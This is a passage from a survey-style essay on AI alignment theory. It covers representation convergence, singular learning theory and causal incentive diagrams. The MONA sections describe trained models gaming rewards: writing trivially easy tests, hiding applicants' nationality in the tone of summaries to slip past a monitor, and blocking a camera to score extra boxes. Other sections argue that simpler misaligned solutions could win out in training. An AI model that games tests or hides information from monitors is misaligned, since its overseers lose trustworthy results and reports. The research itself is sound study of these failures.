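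Training networks on the same data does not guarantee that they will form the same concepts. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Networks with the same architecture learned different representations even when they saw the same data in the same order.

### The tests and rebuttals of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size can inflate some measures of similarity. Wider networks get higher scores on measures that compare representations as a whole, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 12 layers and the other has 32, the best match is chosen from 384 comparisons and can score high by chance.

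To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, and recalculated the best score many times. They counted only the part of the real score above what shuffling usually produced. After this correction, most of the convergence in whole-representation measures disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match.

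Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the agreement about neighbours too. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two models can agree for lack of alternatives. In a set of millions, the vision model finds a car at the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. For one pair of models, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same larger sets, so the measure could still detect agreement there. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of all items, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same as the set grew. At 15 million items, that means comparing lists of 150,000 neighbours, which tests only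 whether models agree about broad categories.

They also checked whether the upward trend had continued, using 55 language models. Judged by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models were no more aligned with vision models than the old trend predicted for much weaker language models. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued. Longer captions improved alignment only up to between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail does not explain the whole gap. Language models ordered pictures within a category very similarly, and vision models also had similar orderings, but the two groups' orderings differed.

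In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, they linked all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. The overlap remained after the correction for chance and generally rose with the models' capacity. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. But the measure is still partly local, because such a network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the total. The overlap could therefore come mostly from shared neighbours.

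These results weaken the Platonic hypothesis more than Wentworth's. Koepke and colleagues are right that models that truly share a representation should agree about fine detail. But people's everyday concepts are mostly coarse, and the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts only that minds share broad categories such as "dog" and "car", not that they rank all dogs in the same order. Alignment may depend on finer distinctions, though, such as the one between an outcome that is good and one that merely looks good, and the evidence of convergence on those is much weaker.

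### The world or human data

A simpler explanation than the structure of the world is that both kinds of model may agree about categories because they learned from data that human concepts had already organized. People wrote the text, took the photographs and decided what to publish. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect broad overlap from shared internet data. Huh and colleagues acknowledged a related bias, which is that AI researchers often try to build systems that reason like people and keep the ones that do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also raises the possibility that some of the apparent alignment comes from chance correlations.

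The distinction matters more for future systems than for current ones. If models have human concepts because they learned from human data, people can still look for those concepts in today's language models. But they could not count on finding them in an AI that learned mostly from its own experience in a simulator or a laboratory. If the concepts come from the structure of the world, such an AI should have them too.

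An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the world and the human contribution independently. Researchers would simulate a world whose natural latents they could calculate, as in Wentworth's original plan, and record it with two very different sensors, such as a camera and a sonar. They would train some networks on recordings from random times and places, and others on recordings that people had selected and described. Each group would include several architectures and training methods. They would then repeat the experiment in a world with different physical laws, keeping the rules for selecting and describing recordings the same.

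If the world's structure causes convergence, networks trained on the random recordings should agree across the two sensors. Their shared variables should match the calculated latents and change when the physical laws do. If human data causes convergence, agreement should be much lower for the random recordings. In the other group, agreement should follow people's descriptions, even where those leave out a natural latent or name something that isn't one. Agreement only among networks with the same architecture would point to the training method. In every case, the researchers would need to correct for chance and use a very large set of test items, or risk repeating the problems Gröger, Koepke and their colleagues found.

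They would also need to show that the networks use their shared variables. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) takes a step in this direction by comparing networks that predict how a situation changes after an action. A stricter test would be to change a variable such as temperature inside one network, make the equivalent change in the other, and see whether both then make the same new predictions.

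## Singular learning theory as a theory of trained networks

Singular learning theory is about why training settles on one solution when others would have scored about as well. Comparisons of finished networks show how much they agree, but don't explain this choice. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has been developing the theory for more than two decades to describe Bayesian learning, and Timaeus and its collaborators apply it to neural networks.

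### Many settings, one function

Classical statistics works best when every setting of the parameters gives different predictions. The loss near the best setting then has the shape of a bowl, and as data accumulate, the posterior narrows to a bell-shaped peak at the bottom. A standard rule for choosing between models, the Bayesian information criterion, rests on this picture. It picks the model with the lowest value of

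$$nL+\frac{d}{2}\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $L$ the average loss, $d$ the number of parameters and the logarithm is natural. The second term is a penalty for complexity. For a network with a billion parameters the penalty is enormous, so the network should do badly on new data, yet large networks do well.

The reasoning fails because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025), a talk by one of the leaders of this work, describes a "dead" unit that never activates, whose outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output. The best settings therefore form lines, surfaces and crossings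 instead of the isolated point assumed in classical statistics.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call a model regular if no two parameter settings give the same predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, which roughly means that any small change to the parameters changes the predictions. All other models are singular. In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) notes that a neural network's Fisher information matrix is not always positive definite, so statisticians can't apply the usual criterion to neural networks directly.

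### Simplicity as volume

Watanabe's replacement for the parameter count comes from asking how many settings are almost as good as the best one. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number $m$, called the multiplicity, has a much weaker effect and equals 1 in these examples:

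| Loss | Settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage when $\varepsilon$ falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | A disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 100-fold |
| $(u+v)^2$ | A strip of width $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $u^4$ | An interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | About 3-fold |

The first model is regular. A regular model with $d$ parameters always has $\lambda=d/2$, which gives the classical penalty. The second model has two parameters, but only their sum matters, so they count as one. The third has one parameter with a single best value, but the loss is so flat around that value that the parameter counts as half.

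Lau and colleagues also describe $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits of information about the parameters' location needed to halve an already small error. A network with a lower $\lambda$ is simpler in this sense. Mathematicians know exact values only for special kinds of network, and Kurumadani's upper bounds cover more kinds. For large networks, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling parameter settings near the trained one.

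### Accuracy against simplicity

A Bayesian learner gives each region $W$ of parameter space a posterior weight proportional to

$$\int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples and $\varphi$ is the prior. Settings whose loss is much more than $1/n$ above the region's minimum contribute almost nothing, because the exponential makes their weight tiny. The weight is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times $V(1/n)$, and $V(1/n)$ is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

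$$F_n(W)=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n+O(\log\log n)$$

The region of parameter space with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior probability. Free energy has a loss term that grows in proportion to the amount of data and a complexity term that grows only with the logarithm of that amount. A simple but less accurate solution can therefore hold most of the probability when data are scarce, but a more accurate one does once there is enough data. Researchers call this internal model selection because the competing "models" are regions of a single network's parameter space.

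Suppose solution A is worse than solution B by 0.001 per sample, and their coefficients are 10 and 15. A has the lower free energy while

$$0.001\,n<5\log n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n}{\log n}<5{,}000$$

which holds until $n$ is about 54,500. The change is abrupt. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of A at 50,000 samples and about 150 to 1 in favour of B at 60,000.

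### From jumps to stages

If parameter space contains many such regions, a Bayesian learner should learn in jumps. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied this in a tiny network trained to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two dimensions. Its weights are six vectors in a plane, and in many good solutions their tips form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves one vector at zero length, has $\lambda=7$ and a loss of 0.06874. The hexagon has $\lambda=8.5$ and a loss of 0.04819. Its coefficient is higher by 3/2 because it constrains three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth vector and a bias, and each adds 1/2. The formula predicts that the posterior will jump from the pentagon to the hexagon as data accumulate, and sampling confirmed this.

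Chen and colleagues then proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that Bayesian transitions of this kind underlie the sudden changes in ordinary training. Under this hypothesis, the number of training steps plays the role of the number of samples, and each sudden drop in loss should come with a rise in $\lambda$, as it did in their toy network.

Developmental interpretability extends the prediction to larger networks, where structure should form in stages that researchers should be able to find by tracking $\lambda$ during training. Hoogland compares this to the development of an embryo, which has far fewer branching points than final cell types, so that someone who understood the branchings would understand most of the result. In the version described in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the neighbourhoods a network passes through during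 training stand in for the regions a Bayesian learner would choose among. That correspondence is still a hypothesis. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that learn from reward, describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in ordinary training.

### Why the intended solution may lose

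*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument about alignment on internal model selection. Developers mostly align models by choosing training data, such as examples to imitate or human preferences between answers. The data determine the shape of the loss, which guides training. Training produces structure inside the network, and that structure determines what the network does in new situations. Two networks with different structures can score equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

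Choosing better data, so that only the intended behaviour gets the lowest possible loss, might not solve this, because free energy also depends on $\lambda$. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network that has really learned them may need a high $\lambda$. A shortcut that agrees with them on nearly every training example could be much simpler. The rarer the examples that expose the shortcut, the less it raises the loss. With coefficients of 10 and 15 again, a shortcut that is worse by only 0.00001 per sample has the lower free energy until about 7.9 million samples.

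Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that are real and common in the data but unwelcome in an AI. One is that acquiring resources or influence helps with almost any goal. Another is that people make worse decisions than a very capable AI would. An AI that had absorbed this might sideline people without openly contradicting them.

They offer the theory as a proof of concept. It shows how training could favor an unsafe solution because it is simpler, but not that unsafe solutions are usually simpler. Showing that would require comparing the learning coefficients of an aligned and a misaligned solution in the same network. A preference for simplicity can also help. In an experiment they cite, a small language-model-style network approached a solution that generalized before it moved to one that memorized, and the generalizing solution had the lower estimated $\lambda$. Reinforcement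 learning complicates the argument further, because an agent's actions affect the data it receives next.

They propose to remedy this by learning to interpret the structure inside networks and to shape that structure by designing the training data, a method they call patterning.

### The steam engine

Hoogland uses a story from the Industrial Revolution to argue that theory is needed. Engineers improved steam engines by tinkering and pushed them to ever higher pressures. In 1817 a boiler on a steam packet exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests, and asked for research into how engines behave as pressure and temperature rise. Hoogland dates thermodynamics to about two to five decades later. He compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's models, and pressure tests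 to evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

The story supports the experimenters at least as well as the theorists. All three of the committee's remedies came from experience, and engineers could use them decades before the theory existed. Thermodynamics also deals mainly with how much work an engine can get out of heat, while the strength of a boiler's metal largely determines whether it bursts. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a better example, nuclear power, which they argue could not operate safely without nuclear physics.

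The other reason for wanting more than tests is the worry that a capable AI might behave well only because someone is testing it. The boiler analogy doesn't support this reason either, because a boiler can't recognize a test and change its behavior.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Watanabe's theorems concern Bayesian learners in the limit of unlimited data, while developers train networks by gradient descent on limited data. Joar Skalse's main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the most detailed critique from within AI safety, was that a function with a low learning coefficient need not be one that anyone would call simple. He is sometimes associated with both complaints about the mismatch between the theorems and practice, but he rejected the one about gradient descent, which he thought similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice.

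In the two-parameter model $f(x)=u^3+vx^4$, $\lambda$ ranks $x^4$ as simpler than the constant function 1. Near the constant function, where $u=1$ and $v=0$, the loss is approximately quadratic in both parameters, so $\lambda=1$. Near $x^4$, where $u=0$ and $v=1$, the loss behaves like $u^6+(v-1)^2$, so $\lambda=1/6+1/2=2/3$. (Skalse's own example was a polynomial with 15 parameters. In it, both functions have $\lambda=5/2$ and differ only in multiplicity, but his conclusion holds.) The theorems apply to such badly designed learners as well as to neural networks, so they can't by themselves explain why networks do so well.

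Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the toy-network paper, largely agreed, replying that $\lambda$ measures how hard it is to represent something with a particular model's parameters, not how complex it is in itself. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters could generalize, but not why neural networks do so on natural data. He saw its value in understanding transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse also thought it promising for that purpose. Hoogland added that in networks, unlike in Skalse's polynomial, simpler functions tend to leave more parameters free, as the dead unit does. Skalse thought this was probably true, but it is an extra assumption about networks. The alignment argument also needs this assumption, since a "simple" shortcut must be simple in the sense of $\lambda$.

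### How much data is enough?

Skalse also found the limit of unlimited data uninteresting, because classical theory already shows that well-behaved learners generalize there, and the puzzle is how networks generalize from less data. Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam replied that Watanabe's result gives a rate as well as a limit. A Bayesian learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by about $\lambda/n$. Murfet said that only experiments can show whether the formulas work at realistic values of $n$, and that they had worked surprisingly well at small values in the toy network.

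*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay by a researcher sympathetic to the work, argues, however, that the formula could in the worst case need a number of samples exponential in the number of parameters. A small change to the loss can also remove an exact singularity. Adding a tiny term to the flat valley from earlier, so that the loss is $u^4+0.0001u^2$, raises the true coefficient $\lambda$ from 1/4 to 1/2, its value for any ordinary parameter. But the extra term matters only when the loss is below about $10^{-8}$. Since the relevant tolerance with $n$ samples is $1/n$, a learner with far fewer than 100 million samples would behave as if $\lambda$ were still 1/4.

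In this example the textbook coefficient is the wrong number to use, and a measurement at the right scale would be more informative. The essay takes a similar view of the field. It praises the experiments, but as measurements of a network's thermodynamics in a broad sense, and such measurements do not depend on any singularity being exact.

### Gradient descent and the posterior

Murfet thought the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian learning was bigger than Skalse did. Several later papers address it. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so training follows a noisy path. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which this path approximately samples from a "tempered" posterior, one that weights the data more or less heavily than Bayes' rule does. The steps must be small, the batches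 must be much smaller than the dataset, and the noise must change slowly as the parameters move.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result of training can depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after training time goes to infinity. If the noise goes to zero first, a network can get stuck in a poor solution. If training time goes to infinity first, even slight noise eventually frees the network.

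In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which regions of low $\lambda$ act as large pores that slow the network's movement. They predict that training ends in a tempered posterior, adjusted for which parameter settings the network can reach. When they trained many copies of a small network on an artificial dataset, the adjusted distribution of solutions closely matched an estimate of the posterior. However, they chose one constant in the adjustment by how well it fit those solutions, and the theory doesn't properly cover adaptive methods such as Adam, which are common in language model training.

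*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes how noise could favour singular solutions. For example, the loss $u^4v^2$ is zero along two crossing lines, $v=0$, where the coefficient is 1/2, and $u=0$, where it is 1/4. If training starts on the line $v=0$ with a little noise, random movement tends to carry the network towards the line $u=0$, because the closer $u$ is to zero, the further $v$ can move from zero without raising the loss much. In Larsson's limiting description, the network then stays on the line $u=0$.

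The result requires noise of equal strength in every direction, and Larsson has not yet proved that the noisy process converges to the limit he describes. It also requires an analytic loss, meaning an especially smooth one, which rules out ReLU networks. Skalse had warned about this using the loss $\min(|u|,|v|)$, which is zero along the same two crossing lines as the smooth loss $u^2v^2$. A random walk under the first loss spends little of its time near the crossing, whereas by Larsson's calculation a walk under the second gets stuck there permanently. The theorem covers only movement among solutions with equal loss, during which $\lambda$ falls. The prediction of stages concerns movement in which $\lambda$ rises as the loss drops, and there is still no comparable theorem about that for gradient descent.

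## Causal diagrams of incentives and language-model agents

Singular learning theorists try to predict which solution training will find. Another group, based mostly at Google DeepMind, studies what the training objective rewards. These researchers ask which parts of the world a system would gain by influencing if it became very good at its objective. They can often answer this from a causal diagram of how the system's choices affect its reward, without looking inside the network.

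### Three tests on a graph

A causal influence diagram is a graph without loops whose arrows show what affects what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) divide its variables into three kinds. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is something it tries to maximize, and a chance node is anything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent sees that variable before choosing. All other arrows represent direct causes.

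Suppose a recommender chooses which posts $D$ to show a user. It has a model $M$ of the user's original opinions $H_1$. The posts may change those opinions to $H_2$, and the number of clicks $U$ depends on both the posts and the new opinions:

$$H_1\to M\to D,\qquad H_1\to H_2,\qquad D\to H_2\to U,\qquad D\to U$$

For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues proved three tests for a variable $X$:

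| Incentive | Question | Condition on paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it saw $X$ before choosing? | After adding an arrow $X\to D$, an unblocked path links $X$ to a utility that $D$ affects |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to changes in $X$? | A directed path runs from $X$ to $D$, using only observations that pass the first test |
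| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent gain utility by using its decision to influence $X$? | A directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility |

The first test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect. Its paths may follow arrows in either direction, and the decision and the agent's other observations count as known. A known variable blocks a path unless two of the path's arrows point into it. If two of the path's arrows do point into a variable, it blocks the path unless that variable, or something it affects, is known.

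All three incentives are possible in the recommender. Seeing the user's real opinions would help it, because the path $H_1\to H_2\to U$ is unblocked. The recommender's choice responds to those opinions through $M$. It can also gain clicks by changing what the user thinks, because of the path $D\to H_2\to U$.

The first two tests can give different results. Suppose a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school, and race affects grades only through the school an applicant attended. Learning an applicant's race would not improve the prediction, so race has no value of information. But race affects the prediction through the school, so there can be a response incentive on race.

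If a variable fails a test, the incentive is absent whatever the numbers are. If it passes, some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the graph doesn't show how strong it would be.

### Removing the incentive to influence users

Suppose a moderate feed does not change a user's opinions and earns 50 clicks. An inflammatory feed would earn 40 clicks if the user's opinions stayed the same, but it makes them more extreme and earns 70. A recommender rewarded for clicks chooses the inflammatory feed. Of its 70 clicks, 30 depend on the change in opinions, and this dependence is the instrumental control incentive.

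Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, calculated from the model of the user's original opinions. The utility now depends only on $D$ and $M$, so no path from the decision to the utility passes through $H_2$. The recommender chooses the moderate feed, which has 50 predicted clicks to the other feed's 40. The redesign removes only the reward for influencing opinions, so the recommender would still influence them if the posts with the most predicted clicks happened to do so.

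### Which systems are agents?

Anyone drawing such a diagram has to decide which parts of a system are agents and what they are trying to achieve. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Its example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse learns that the cheese is now on the right only 10% of the time, it will start going left. A rock blocking a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

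Kenton and colleagues record this kind of adaptation by giving every variable an extra node for its mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. They then found that the redesigned recommender could still fail, because developers usually train a click model on past users, including users whose opinions the feed had already changed. Such a model would predict 70 clicks for the inflammatory feed, and the recommender would choose that feed again. *Agent Incentives* had warned against using such a model, but its diagram is the same for a good click model and a bad one. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the path tests are reliable only if no mechanism except the agent's own policy responds to other mechanisms.

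Paul Christiano had raised a similar problem. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If someone draws only the critic as an agent, the tests wrongly imply that the system has no incentive to influence the world. A correct diagram has two agents, but the 2021 tests apply only to diagrams with one.

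Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent after training ends because it no longer adapts, though the process that trained it is an agent. But a language model with fixed parameters can be told in its prompt that an action now has different consequences, and may act differently as a result, so experiments are needed to determine whether it meets the definition.

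### The world models that capable agents must contain

Ward and colleagues, cited in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), have also used causal models to define intention and deception. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have served it equally well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, the recommender intends to change opinions if the moderate feed would have earned as many clicks from a user whose opinions were going to change regardless. An agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not believe.

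Applying these definitions requires a causal model of the agent's environment, which may be very hard to construct. Richens and Everitt argue that a sufficiently adaptable agent must already have learned such a model. They assume that the agent's regret is low, which infra-Bayesian researchers try to prove, and work out what the agent must know.

Suppose an agent bets on whether $Y$ will be 0 or 1, and an experimenter forces $Y$ to 0 in a known share $p$ of cases. If $Y$ would otherwise be 1 with probability $\theta$, the best bet switches from 1 to 0 when $(1-p)\theta=\tfrac12$. So if an agent bets optimally and switches at $p=0.375$, then $\theta=0.8$. If the switching point moves when the experimenter changes another variable $X$, then $X$ influences $Y$. Richens and Everitt generalize this method to recover all the causes of the agent's utility from its policy. When the agent's regret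 is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret. But the theorem requires the agent to do well under a very large set of changes to its environment, and it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop that last restriction and consider agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and each state is reachable from every other. Suppose the agent achieves every goal of up to $n$ successive steps with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines the probability $P$ of each result of each action, with an error of at most

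$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and uses the agent's choice as evidence about which is easier. For an event with probability one half and $\delta=0.1$, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.11 for 51-step goals and 0.05 for 201-step goals. However, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about these probabilities.

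They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the work and addresses its restriction to fully visible environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper from an AI developer, cites the 2025 theorem as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which agents work.

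The safety application is much less developed. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check the agent's plans. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, and the agent might not use it to plan. A language model that can browse the web could also face far too many situations for anyone to query it about each one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalize the related problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, and presents an impossibility result.

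### How goal-directed are language models?

An agent might know how to achieve a goal and still make little effort. To measure this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared each model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

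In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm. If a model can measure well enough to average 16.2 cm but averages 15.9, it gains 0.9 cm over a random pair out of a possible 1.2, so its score is $0.9/1.2=0.75$. The researchers estimated measuring ability from a separate task in which the model only had to find one block's height.

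In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and then build them despite random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it said it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something general about a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

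These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The study also left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's replies. The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity instead.

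*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may be due to lack of ability. It therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, simple classifiers used to detect information about the goal in a network's internal activity. The agent it studied was affected by irrelevant cues that resembled goals, but coped with changes to the task that left its difficulty the same.

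### MONA: an incentive argument put to experiment

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used causal influence diagrams to design a training method against hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the fact that it no longer works. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a$ in state $s_i$ to maximize its immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) maximizes only

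$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Under ordinary training, paths run from each action through later states to later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control those states. Under MONA, later rewards are not part of the objective for the current action, so these paths disappear. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. MONA also does not prevent one-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

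Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on the unseen tests.

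In the second, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's unfavourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

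The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent that pushed in one box in 10 steps would score 0.9, while one that hacked the task by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes in 20 steps would score 1.8. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents from the original researchers' data. Ordinary training produced hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, while MONA produced no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

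In the most informative test of the incentive argument, a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. This restored a path from the summary through the eventual decision to the reward. The model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, even though training was still short-sighted.

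The researchers built all three settings to make hacking possible, and the two with language models had only two steps. The grid agents' overseer was unrealistically good, because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy already known to behave as intended. Heath tried overseers that had to learn what to approve of. With the best one, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training (at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work), so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the overseer prevents it.

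MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### From incentives to behaviour

An incentive describes what an optimal policy would do, but a trained network may have habits from other training. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still avoided mentioning it and hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and so rarely discovered that mentioning it was rewarded. They also warn that a model could reward hack because of a "character" that other training gave it, even if MONA removed the incentive.

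A more basic objection is that a text predictor may not be optimizing anything in the world. Everitt and colleagues allow in their goal-directedness paper that language models might not be best understood as agents. A diagram of pretraining supports part of this objection. The model's prediction affects its loss, but it does not affect the next word, which somebody has already written. No path leads from the prediction through the world to the loss, so pretraining gives the model no incentive to influence anything. The model may still learn to imitate people who try to influence things, and the diagram can't be used to predict when it will.

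Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks adds the missing paths, so the theory applies better to recent agents than to the original text predictors. But the correct diagram is harder to draw because it would have to include human raters, automatic checks and several stages of training, any of which could contain an unnoticed path like the one in the click model.

The theory is easiest to test by comparing two systems whose training differs in only one causal path. If the predicted incentive matters, training should increase the agent's influence on a variable only when that path is present. Both agents must be capable of the behaviour and have tried it during training, since otherwise they could not have learned whether it is rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues checked that both kinds of agent had tried multi-step hacks.

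A second test follows from the definition in *Discovering Agents*. Suppose an agent flatters users to get better ratings, and someone credibly tells it that flattery no longer affects its ratings. If it stops, the flattery was a means to better ratings. If it continues, flattery is a habit or something the agent pursues for its own sake, and the diagram of its training does not explain its current behaviour.

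Two findings would count heavily against the theory. One is repeated evidence that MONA training itself, with an overseer who sees no outcomes, makes multi-step hacks more common. The other is an ordinarily trained agent that knows of a profitable hack, has often tried it in training, and uses it no more after long training than before. A single multi-step hack by a MONA-trained agent would not refute the theory, because the agent could have acquired the tendency in earlier training.

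## The argument for working on current models first

MONA's designers began with an argument about incentives and then tested it experimentally. Most safety researchers at AI companies instead start from misbehaviour in their existing models.

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued for concentrating on familiar kinds of AI system. He thought people might build AGI by scaling up known methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and he put the chance of this "prosaic AGI" at more than 10%. Researchers already knew roughly what such a system would look like, so they could start trying to align it, and waiting for the missing details would help them little. If four designs are equally likely and each needs a completely different solution, a researcher who picks one now has a one in four chance of being right, so knowing the right design in advance would make the work at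 most four times as productive.

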